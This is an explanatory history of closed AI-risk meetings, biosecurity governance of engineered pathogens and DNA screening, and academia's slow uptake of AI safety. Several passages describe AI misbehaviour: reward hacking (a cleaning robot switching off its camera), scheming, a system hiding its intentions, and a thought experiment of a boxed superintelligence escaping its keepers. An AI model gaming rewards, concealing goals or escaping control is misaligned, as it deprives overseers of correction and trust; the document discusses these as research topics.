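The most persistent drawback of these meetings was their narrow guest list. When FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019, the seven presenters listed in *Technical Workshop Summary* (Krueger, 2019) all came from DeepMind, OpenAI, CHAI, FHI or MIRI. One of them was Viktoriya Krakovna, by then at DeepMind, who had co-founded FLI, helped to organise the 2015 conference and summarised the 2017 workshop.

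When organisers invite people on the recommendation of earlier guests, someone who thinks the whole subject is misguided is unlikely to attend the first meeting, and so can't recommend a like-minded colleague for the second. Relying on existing contacts does save time, and an independent researcher told Transformer that it was much easier to work with people he already knew because he had to vet strangers. The same article warned of a bubble in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

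Anonymous reviewers at large conferences decided whether to accept CHAI's technical papers, but the judgements behind the research got less outside scrutiny. For example, Andrew Critch and David Krueger's long analysis of which kinds of AI research bear on human extinction came out in 2020 as a freely available report rather than a conference paper. A little over half of the participants in CHAI's 2020 workshop said it had led them to make significant changes to their work. They may have heard good arguments, or people who already agreed may have been growing more alike, and CHAI's survey doesn't show which.

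Organisers knew of the problem and tried to fix it. In 2019 Krakovna co-organised a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, partly to bring researchers on near-term and long-term safety together. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) put fairness in the same scheme as side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. CHAI's 2021 workshop drew participants from more than 100 institutions. For 2026 it opened its poster session to anyone and guaranteed a place to the presenter of each accepted poster (*CHAI 2026 Workshop Open Call for Posters*, 2026). But CHAI still invited most of its roughly 250 guests and applied the Chatham House rule.

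The appearance of secrecy also did harm, and the organisers could have avoided much of it. The meeting must have looked conspiratorial to anyone who knew only that billionaires and AI executives had met on an island with no reporters present. The timetable and slides correct that impression, but only for people who look for them. Russell was arguing on BBC radio that AI might threaten humanity, so most of the public wasn't being kept from that argument.

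Yet the public had no part in drafting the 23 principles, although some of the companies that would come to dominate AI were involved. In its 2020 report, CHAI quoted Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. Berg had concluded from that meeting that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out regulation with the wider public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research.

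### Engineered pathogens and CHAI

No available record shows that CHAI's meetings covered engineered pathogens. The 2023 workshop had eight subjects, from the alignment of language models to human cognition, and none was biological. CHAI (2024) said its topics ranged from the societal effects of AI to "adversarial robustness", or resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. The poster call in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists 15 areas of AI safety without mentioning pathogens, although it invites work on other topics. Participants may well have discussed pathogens informally, but the organisers didn't publish those conversations.

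The nearest connection is through Russell, who became the first director of a separate Berkeley centre on ethics and science, the Kavli Center. Its first three topics were gene editing, AI and neuroscience. Cambridge's CSER, by contrast, had a broader remit and did work on biology. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes CSER's staff of about a dozen as publishing on the regulation of synthetic biology.

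During this period, closed discussions about pathogens mostly took place among people outside Russell's group. They had a reason for discretion that his group largely lacked, because an accurate account of how to make a virus more dangerous can help someone to do it. AI leaders' preoccupation with pathogens came later. In July 2026, when journalists for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asked them in private what they feared most, almost all named a killer pathogen. By then, AI systems contained far more biological knowledge than those of 2017.

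## Engineered pathogens: why discussion was restricted and how AI entered it

People who worry about engineered pathogens, disease-causing organisms that someone has deliberately altered or built, have to be careful how they explain the worry. Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* used that name for risks that come from spreading true information. Recipes for dangerous viruses are one example, but news that something can be done also saves an attacker the trouble of finding out, and a loud public warning may give the idea to somebody who would never have had it. Specialists may therefore feel unable to publish their best evidence that a danger is real, so outsiders have to take their word for it.

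Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg added an argument about who should decide, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories make the same hazardous discovery, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Deciding together is safer, but it requires a body to make the decision. The United States set up such a body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in the mid-2000s.

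### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half the patients with confirmed infections. Both groups had made forms of it that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic, and the US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for the work.

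In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider cuts if governments found a way to get the full papers to scientists with a good reason to read them, such as those who monitor flu in birds. Governments had no such system, and export controls and freedom of information laws made it hard to set one up quickly. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

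The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Members said that the new drafts were clearer about the risks, that Fouchier had explained that his virus was less deadly in the animals than press reports had implied, and that they had heard more about how the findings could help with surveillance. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result.

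The evidence had changed somewhat between December and March, but it probably also mattered that the board had no trusted way to share the details with only some people, so it had to choose between everybody and nobody. The board was also deciding only after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

Officials then began to intervene earlier. In the same week as the second vote, the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for "dual use", meaning that the results could be used for harm as well as good. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced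 a special review for such proposals.

That review was itself confidential. *Science* reported in 2019 that the panel had approved further H5N1 projects without a public announcement. This secrecy is much harder to justify than withholding a method, since reviewers could usually explain why they approved a grant without teaching anyone to make a virus.

### Why a closed discussion in biology could end in a rule

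These arguments had faults, but they led to decisions that somebody could carry out. Biology had unusually many institutions and rules for this. The year after the 1975 Asilomar meeting, the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, and universities that wanted its money had to follow them. An official convinced of a danger in a private meeting could therefore act on it by changing the terms of a grant. By 2011 biology also had biosafety committees, federal controls on the most dangerous pathogens, professional societies used to dealing with regulators, and a treaty banning biological weapons.

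AI had a scientific society, AAAI, but no safety rules comparable to those in biology and no agency to enforce them. When attendees at FLI's Asilomar conference agreed on 23 principles in 2017, there was no agency to take them up. This gap may explain more about the slow official response to AI risk than the closed meetings do, because biologists also met in private.

But biology's rules had large gaps. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace companies' screening of DNA orders back to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus chemically. They describe what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and private bodies. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, but companies did not have to use it. Jason Gammack, whose company supplies synthetic DNA, still called the industry's shared protocol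 "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

### Five hours at the Hotel Washington

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics and biological weapons, brought the two fields together on 29 November 2023, when it invited 51 people to a meeting at a Washington hotel. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sent staff, as did the White House and several government departments, and British officials joined remotely. The discussion was not for attribution, so that participants could speak candidly about which new legal requirements AI developers should face.

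Afterwards the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a full list of names, the agenda and four pages of recommendations in *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023). ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the overlap of AI and biology.) The centre wanted the government to block the release of highly capable models until independent evaluators had tested whether the models could help someone start a pandemic and developers had dealt with any risks the tests found. It also proposed random checks, compulsory no-blame reporting of incidents, and a law making developers liable if they fell below a set standard of care.

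But the centre said that these were its own views, and outsiders can't tell whether the people from Meta or OpenAI agreed with them. One question on the agenda was whether bad test results should trigger a mandatory pause in development. The recommendations don't mention a pause, and readers can't tell whether the participants rejected the idea or the centre left it out for some other reason.

The meeting also shows that agencies lacked the power to make any of the AI recommendations compulsory, since one recommendation was that Congress give them that power. The flu board's members could at least advise agencies that already controlled the grants.

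Much of the reasoning did become public. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague, and that evaluators should concentrate on whether it makes a pandemic or similarly large harm more likely, whatever the user intends. Five of the paper's seven authors had been present for the private discussions. They drew on decades of work by biologists on which experiments deserve special caution, which the AI field could use straight away because doing so required no new law.

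### Mirror life: specialists decide to go public

In December 2024, 38 scientists departed from the culture of discretion by publicly warning about an organism that nobody had made. Their warning appeared in *Science* and in a technical report of about 300 pages. "Mirror life" would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in living things. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural checks. The group included Tom Inglesby, who had opened the Johns Hopkins meeting, and some scientists who had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

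They had decent reasons for going public. They estimated that making such an organism was at least a decade away, so a warning would give little immediate help to anyone who wanted to misuse it. The people who most needed to hear it were pursuing the goal out of curiosity in ordinary chemistry and biology departments, and were too scattered for a private meeting to reach them all. The unilateralist's curse is usually a reason for keeping quiet, but here it was a reason to tell everyone, because a scientist who had never heard the argument might have gone ahead in good faith.

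"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and for funders to refuse to support it, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. It did not call for a ban on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Scientists discussed the question at a meeting in California in February 2025 marking fifty years since Asilomar, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. Much of the debate shifted to which research should be restricted, because some chemists feared that limits on early steps would stop valuable work that was nowhere near creating a living cell.

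Restraint still depended mostly on scientists and funders keeping to it voluntarily. Even so, the episode shows that at least some serious biological risks can be discussed in public. It is a less useful guide to AI, because few people stood to lose much money by giving up mirror bacteria, while AI companies were already spending heavily on the technology they had been warned about.

### The two worries join

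By 2025, specialists on pathogens and on AI were increasingly signing the same documents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, hosted one of them, the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). The signatories included Bengio, the geneticist George Church, Inglesby, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and people from Anthropic and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. They said that AI might make misuse easier for people with little expertise, and might also increase the maximum damage that skilled people could do. They thought the more damaging misuse by skilled people could become feasible "within the next few years" without adequate safeguards, though they admitted that the timing was uncertain.

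The worst case they described was a pandemic as damaging as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse". They did not say that it could end humanity, and the Johns Hopkins centre had likewise written of "global loss of life". This probably made the alliance easier to build. A health official can sign a warning about pandemics without taking a position on superintelligence, and a computer scientist who thinks extinction is possible can sign it too. But we can infer little from the signature about whether the official also thinks extinction is possible.

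The Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable of over 50 experts in June 2025, with FLI as partner and funder. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, published in January 2026, described broad agreement that AI was changing biological risk, but much less confidence about how to measure the change. One participant pointed out that some of the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Several wanted results published in two versions, with general findings for the public and sensitive details for a smaller group, much the same arrangement that the H5N1 board had wanted but couldn't get.

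In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar again, this time to discuss AI alongside both nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) later argued for a standing forum in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. They reasoned that AI companies tend to notice a new capability first, while weapons experts are better placed to judge whether it is dangerous.

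In July 2026, Axios reported that AI leaders privately feared a killer pathogen above all, though it described this scenario as plausible but not likely. The fear was already public. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had signed a public letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported.

The executives were asking for rules on another industry. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which favours screening, observes that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and that the cost to AI development is small. This explains why the letter was easy for the executives to sign, but it doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers, who would bear the cost, also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening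 and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement from a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

### What happened when novices tried

The sceptics' best evidence comes from experiments. Pannu and colleagues summarised two small early studies in which people planned an imaginary attack, some with a chatbot's help and others using only internet searches. The chatbot made no statistically significant difference. But carrying out a plan takes much more than writing one, so even a large difference would have been hard to interpret.

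Hong and colleagues reported a much better test in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then worked for several weeks on real laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills relevant to biological misuse. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group.

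This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence that the chatbots were no help at all. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the main measure could have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In a later analysis that pooled those tasks, its estimated chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the other group, with an uncertainty range from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

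A common explanation for why the models didn't help more is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed transcripts from what appears to be the same trial. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models often gave wrong advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. This makes the models' limited help less reassuring, because developers can reduce errors in a model's advice more easily than they can give a novice years of practice.

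The models in the trial were also more than a year old by late 2026, and no comparable trial of newer ones seems to have appeared by October. The NTI signatories thought AI might extend the limits of what skilled scientists could do, but the trial did not test that group. Several participants in the federation's roundtable warned against overconfidence in either direction, which seems right on the present evidence. A government could reasonably take cheap precautions now while paying for better trials.

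### A rule about DNA orders

Screening is the precaution most of these people agree on. A supplier checks whether an order matches dangerous genetic material and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (April 2024) presented this as a way to reduce the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies", so AI was already part of the official case for screening by then. The framework tied the checks to federal research funding. However, an executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, part of the US health department.

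The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, the White House issued a wider policy on high-risk biology in July 2026, which also called for monitoring the dangers of AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that some categories of research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, were "too risky to pursue". In 2012, the government's advisers had been arguing about whether to publish the results of such research.

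The new screening policy followed on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. The old framework relied heavily on suppliers vouching for themselves, but now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

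This is an unusually firm result by the tests of institutional uptake that apply to AI risk generally, because an agency has a continuing duty and the penalties are real. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and a later administration could rewrite it. Congress could extend it to everyone, and members of both parties have backed bills to do so. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes one that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum to a rare combination of bipartisan support, industry support and recent biosecurity incidents, but lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles.

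Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy was unsure, however, whether NIST would get the money for its new duties, which the policy makes "subject to the availability of funding". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

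## Why most academics stayed away, and how far that has changed

Until about 2022, most academics regarded superintelligence as a fringe subject, so people who worried about it usually couldn't take their concern to their own departments, journals and funders, as biologists worried about pathogens could. Participants and critics have offered at least half a dozen explanations for this, and most are partly true. But a good explanation should also fit the timing of the sharp rise in academic interest over the past few years, and several of the popular ones don't fit it.

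### A subject without a department

Departments hire people whose work their members can judge, and doctoral students need supervisors and examiners who know the field. Loss of control over AI involves computer science, philosophy, economics and international relations, so no department was clearly responsible for it. Sandberg's account of FHI's early search for grants fits this explanation.

People still disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a simple definition, that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They found that this does not match how people in the field talk, since many of them have catastrophes from future systems in mind.

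The lack of a disciplinary home probably slowed academic work on AI risk, but biosecurity also crosses disciplines, and Johns Hopkins still housed it. Nor does the lack of a home explain much about why AI researchers stayed away, because getting a machine to do what its designer intends is plainly a problem for computer scientists. CHAI fitted into Berkeley's AI laboratory without much trouble.

### Claims that nobody could test

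Machine-learning researchers usually settle arguments by running experiments. For most of this period, the people worried about superintelligence had no suitable system to test, so they relied on thought experiments, some of them extravagant.

In the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, Krueger describes a kind of story people used to tell on LessWrong. Keepers ask an isolated superintelligence one yes-or-no question a day. It infers what the outside world is like from tiny rounding errors in its hardware, then devises a trick to escape. Since nobody knew how clever a superintelligence would be, the storytellers assumed it could be arbitrarily clever. Many listeners objected to that assumption, and they had a point, because no experiment or safeguard can count against a story about a machine with unlimited abilities.

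Yudkowsky had defended this sort of reasoning in 2001. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes that few drivers will come, while a cautious engineer assumes that far more will come than expected, in much heavier vehicles. A scientist reporting what the evidence supports is like the forecaster, and a person deciding whether a machine is safe to build is like the engineer. Some of the disagreement probably arose because people were answering different questions.

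Of the explanations, the difficulty of testing claims about AI risk best fits the timing of the change. More researchers became interested once large language models arrived and they could look for deception or misplaced goals in a real system. This explanation works less well for other fields, since philosophers and theoretical physicists spend whole careers on claims that nobody can test.

### Science fiction and effective altruism

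Academics can't read everything, so they often judge unfamiliar work by the people and ideas associated with it. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, told the publication Transformer that colleagues were as suspicious as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The online forum LessWrong carried technical work on alignment alongside posts on transhumanism and eugenics. Krueger warned its users that their more confident claims made some established researchers see them as poorly informed and overconfident.

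The comparison with science fiction has lasted too. In September 2026 Ng was still calling extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

Other critics object to the field's intellectual origins. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect those origins to the eugenics tradition through transhumanism, effective altruism and several related ideologies. Effective altruism was also embarrassed in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into its causes, including AI safety, and then his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

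These associations surely put some people off. But academic neglect was deepest in the 2000s, when effective altruism barely existed, and interest in AI safety grew quickly in the three years after FTX collapsed. A person's friends and donors are also not evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control.

### Careers and peer review

Suppose a doctoral student in 2014 wanted to study how a machine might resist being switched off. Conference reviewers would have had no standard test for her method and few earlier results to compare it with, and a hiring committee would later have counted her accepted papers. However serious she thought the danger was, image recognition would have been a much safer career choice.

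A commenter on Krueger's LessWrong post *Publish or perish* (2023) described showing articles from the forum to people who worked in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't connect the idea to code or mathematics, so they couldn't even say it was wrong.

The career incentives that kept academics away now draw some of them in. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of an AI model do, became popular with the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and organisations motivated largely by catastrophic risk). Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics had embraced it because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Career incentives strengthen the views a field already holds, but they don't explain how AI researchers came to hold them.

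### Private money

US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to donors, usually ones with ties to effective altruism. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of powerful AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer.

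The recipients, donors and companies also know one another well. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has hired from both AI companies and donor organisations. It began as a project of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Sources who spoke to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thought people generally handled such ties in good faith, but an outsider could reasonably wonder whether they could criticise one another.

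Nathan Matias, who studies technology independently of the industry, is more suspicious. In *Strange Stability* (2026), he wonders whether the well-funded people who issue apocalyptic warnings want something like the military-industrial complex and the job security it brings. He admits that his own call for independent testing of AI is also a bid for money. His suspicion doesn't fit the early history very well, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave the same warnings when there was little money in it.

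Private funding seems to have resulted from academics' reluctance more than it caused it. But it may have kept the field apart from mainstream academia for longer, because researchers funded by donors had less need to persuade sceptical reviewers.

### Why the work stayed on forums

*Publish or perish* is Krueger's condensed version of several conversations with safety researchers outside universities and the big companies. He urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. They answered that this was a lot of trouble and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write such papers. He suggested learning or hiring help, but they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. He concluded that funders should make funding depend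 on work that outsiders could read.

He also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing protects a researcher's position, because newcomers must talk to him and nobody more skilled is likely to arrive and show that his work is wrong.

Many readers agreed with Krueger's main point, but some raised good objections. One was that forum posts are free and often easier to read than papers, so it isn't obvious what the barrier is. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour, not accusing them of bad motives. A former academic working on alignment thought that preparing conference papers could cut some people's useful research by half or more. He estimated that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas through blog posts and conversation than would have read them in a journal.

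Another reader answered that publication is a public good. The author does the work and other people get most of the benefit, so authors will publish too little even when each is judging sensibly for himself. He added that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly spot that somebody had already done the work. This seems the better argument, at least for the typical researcher, since the man with the neuroscientist readers was unusually energetic about finding them.

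The slowness of academic publishing mattered as well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who expect superintelligence within two years have reason not to wait. But the forums also restrict who can join. To become a member of the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

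This habit explains why many academics hadn't read the work, but not why they were unmoved by the parts they could easily find, such as Bostrom's papers or *Superintelligence*.

### Outsiders study the field

Sociologists have studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers, and its prize competitions.

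Earlier work begins with an imaginary computing student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Each step is reasonable, but by the end the same community has supplied her moral concern, her career plan and her sources of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up these findings and proposes a code of conduct as a remedy. Researchers would share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders needn't rely on reputation.

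Some insiders had the same worry about the campus groups. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that many organisers in 2022 and 2023 were not experts in AI, and that wanting to recruit people gave them a reason not to check the arguments too carefully.

Ahmed's team studied a single community, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compare it with AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and surveillance from existing systems. They searched more than 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model, kept 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped which researchers had written papers together.

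About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, either AI safety or AI ethics. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers, so ethicists were nearly as inward-looking by this measure. The separation may be less complete than these figures suggest, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields.

### Were the arguments simply weak?

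Many sceptics think academics stayed away because the case wasn't good enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint from outside the universities in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They would like to answer those critics, but they find no standard argument to respond to and no single text on which the AI safety community agrees. Bareis and colleagues had found much the same lack of support in the academic literature.

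Research on real models has not ended the dispute. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with experiments fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language. The paper warns that people who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into odd behaviour, as the ape researchers did with their animals. It treats the risk as serious and calls for better experiments.

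The sceptics are right that the early arguments couldn't establish that catastrophe was likely, but there isn't much sign that most academics examined those arguments and rejected them, as the sceptics' explanation implies. The 2009 panel published almost no reasons for its scepticism. Krueger describes academics who wrote off alignment as "very fringe" without looking into it. In surveys, a good many AI researchers gave the danger a probability that they would find alarming if it were the risk of a plane crash, and those who study something else have not refuted the argument by doing so.

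A reader of the Mechanize essay added that accepting only experimental evidence rules out some legitimate arguments in advance. That's true, but it doesn't help an outsider decide which untested arguments to believe.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, six researchers found a way of raising the subject that asked much less of their colleagues. Three of them worked at Google, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Its authors thought talk of superintelligence tended to make the discussion needlessly speculative, so they used examples such as a cleaning robot and set out five problems:

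- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check everything it does, so it must learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: it should try new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

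This appealed to people who run experiments because a student can program such a problem, measure the result and compare it with somebody else's method. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for delivering a box and loses one for every second it takes. The direct route takes 10 seconds and breaks a vase, for a score of 90. The detour takes 14 seconds and scores 86, so the robot breaks the vase. A penalty of 20 points for broken vases makes the detour score higher, but it doesn't protect a lamp or a cat in the same room. The research problem is to write a general penalty for disturbing things, without making it so large that the robot scores best by standing still.

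These technical problems still reflected the older worries. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects to Bostrom's paperclip story, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. The same year, a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety.

The restatement let researchers work on safe exploration even if they thought talk of extinction was nonsense. That was part of its attraction, but it means that the growing number of safety papers is poor evidence of growing concern about extinction. The five problems also barely covered the step in Bostrom's argument where a system behaves well until nobody can stop it. This fault is harder to notice than a robot switching off its camera, because a system that hides its intentions appears to be working properly.

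Work on measurable problems also produced scores, which companies like to report. Some critics call it "safetywashing" to treat a good benchmark result as proof that a system is safe.

### Is the field still insular?

One reader who commented on Transformer's article about the field's insularity thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date. Before ChatGPT, safety programmes had recruited heavily among effective altruists and rationalists (the circle around LessWrong) because that was where the interested people were, but by 2025 one training organisation was advertising on LinkedIn. The reader also pointed out that many kinds of organisation do the research, from government institutes to start-ups, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

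Another of Transformer's readers said that most participants in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, now publish at a main conference, and mentioned the UK AI Security Institute's efforts to involve traditional academics. A third defended insularity, arguing that fast-moving fields need it and that academic committees would ruin this one.

The claim about recruitment is plausible, although anonymous comments are weak evidence and some of these readers plainly work in the field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise describes a field that has responded to its critics by broadening to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems rather than single models. The defence of insularity is less convincing. A small group of friends may well produce a good idea faster than a committee, but the AI safety community is asking governments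 and the public to act on its conclusions, so they have reason to want someone outside the group to check those conclusions.

### Students, papers, posts and grants

The clearest change is among students. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said that academia was "not hurting for students".

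Harvard now teaches the subject for credit in *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026). Applicants had to complete an assignment before the autumn term, with no guarantee of a place. The lectures cover reward hacking, AI systems that improve themselves, biosecurity and regulation, and the course includes a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman in October.

Paper counts are harder to interpret. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 conference papers as purely about safety, just under 3 percent of those they searched. That is far more than a fringe subject would produce, but the category includes ordinary work on robustness by researchers who may never think about extinction.

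*Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reported strong demand for philosophers of AI in an otherwise bleak market for humanities scholars. This demand doesn't necessarily reflect more academic interest in existential risk. The article uses "existential questions" to mean questions about knowledge and humanity, and a philosopher can get one of these jobs by studying whether a chatbot understands what it writes.

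In September 2026, the University of British Columbia unintentionally illustrated the gap between expertise in AI and expertise in extinction risk. After a former Anthropic employee's warning about human extinction made the news, *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026) offered journalists a list of staff to interview. The first four were a law lecturer, two computer scientists and a historian. Their listed expertise included AI law, AI ethics, the economy and social media platforms, but not alignment or loss of control. The university may well have had other staff who studied extinction risk, but it listed these four first.

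Public money has started to arrive, in modest amounts. One of Transformer's readers cited a £15 million British grant programme that could pay for only half the projects its organisers wanted to support. If that is right, Britain is now short of money rather than willing researchers. The £15 million is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving had spent in under two years.

### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

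The best-known academic centre for the subject, FHI, missed most of this growth. It closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. From 2020 the faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

Outsiders have mostly heard the institute's side. The university may have had other reasons to distance itself from the institute. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and two months later Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. Either event may have hardened attitudes, but the hiring freeze came before both, so neither can have started the trouble.

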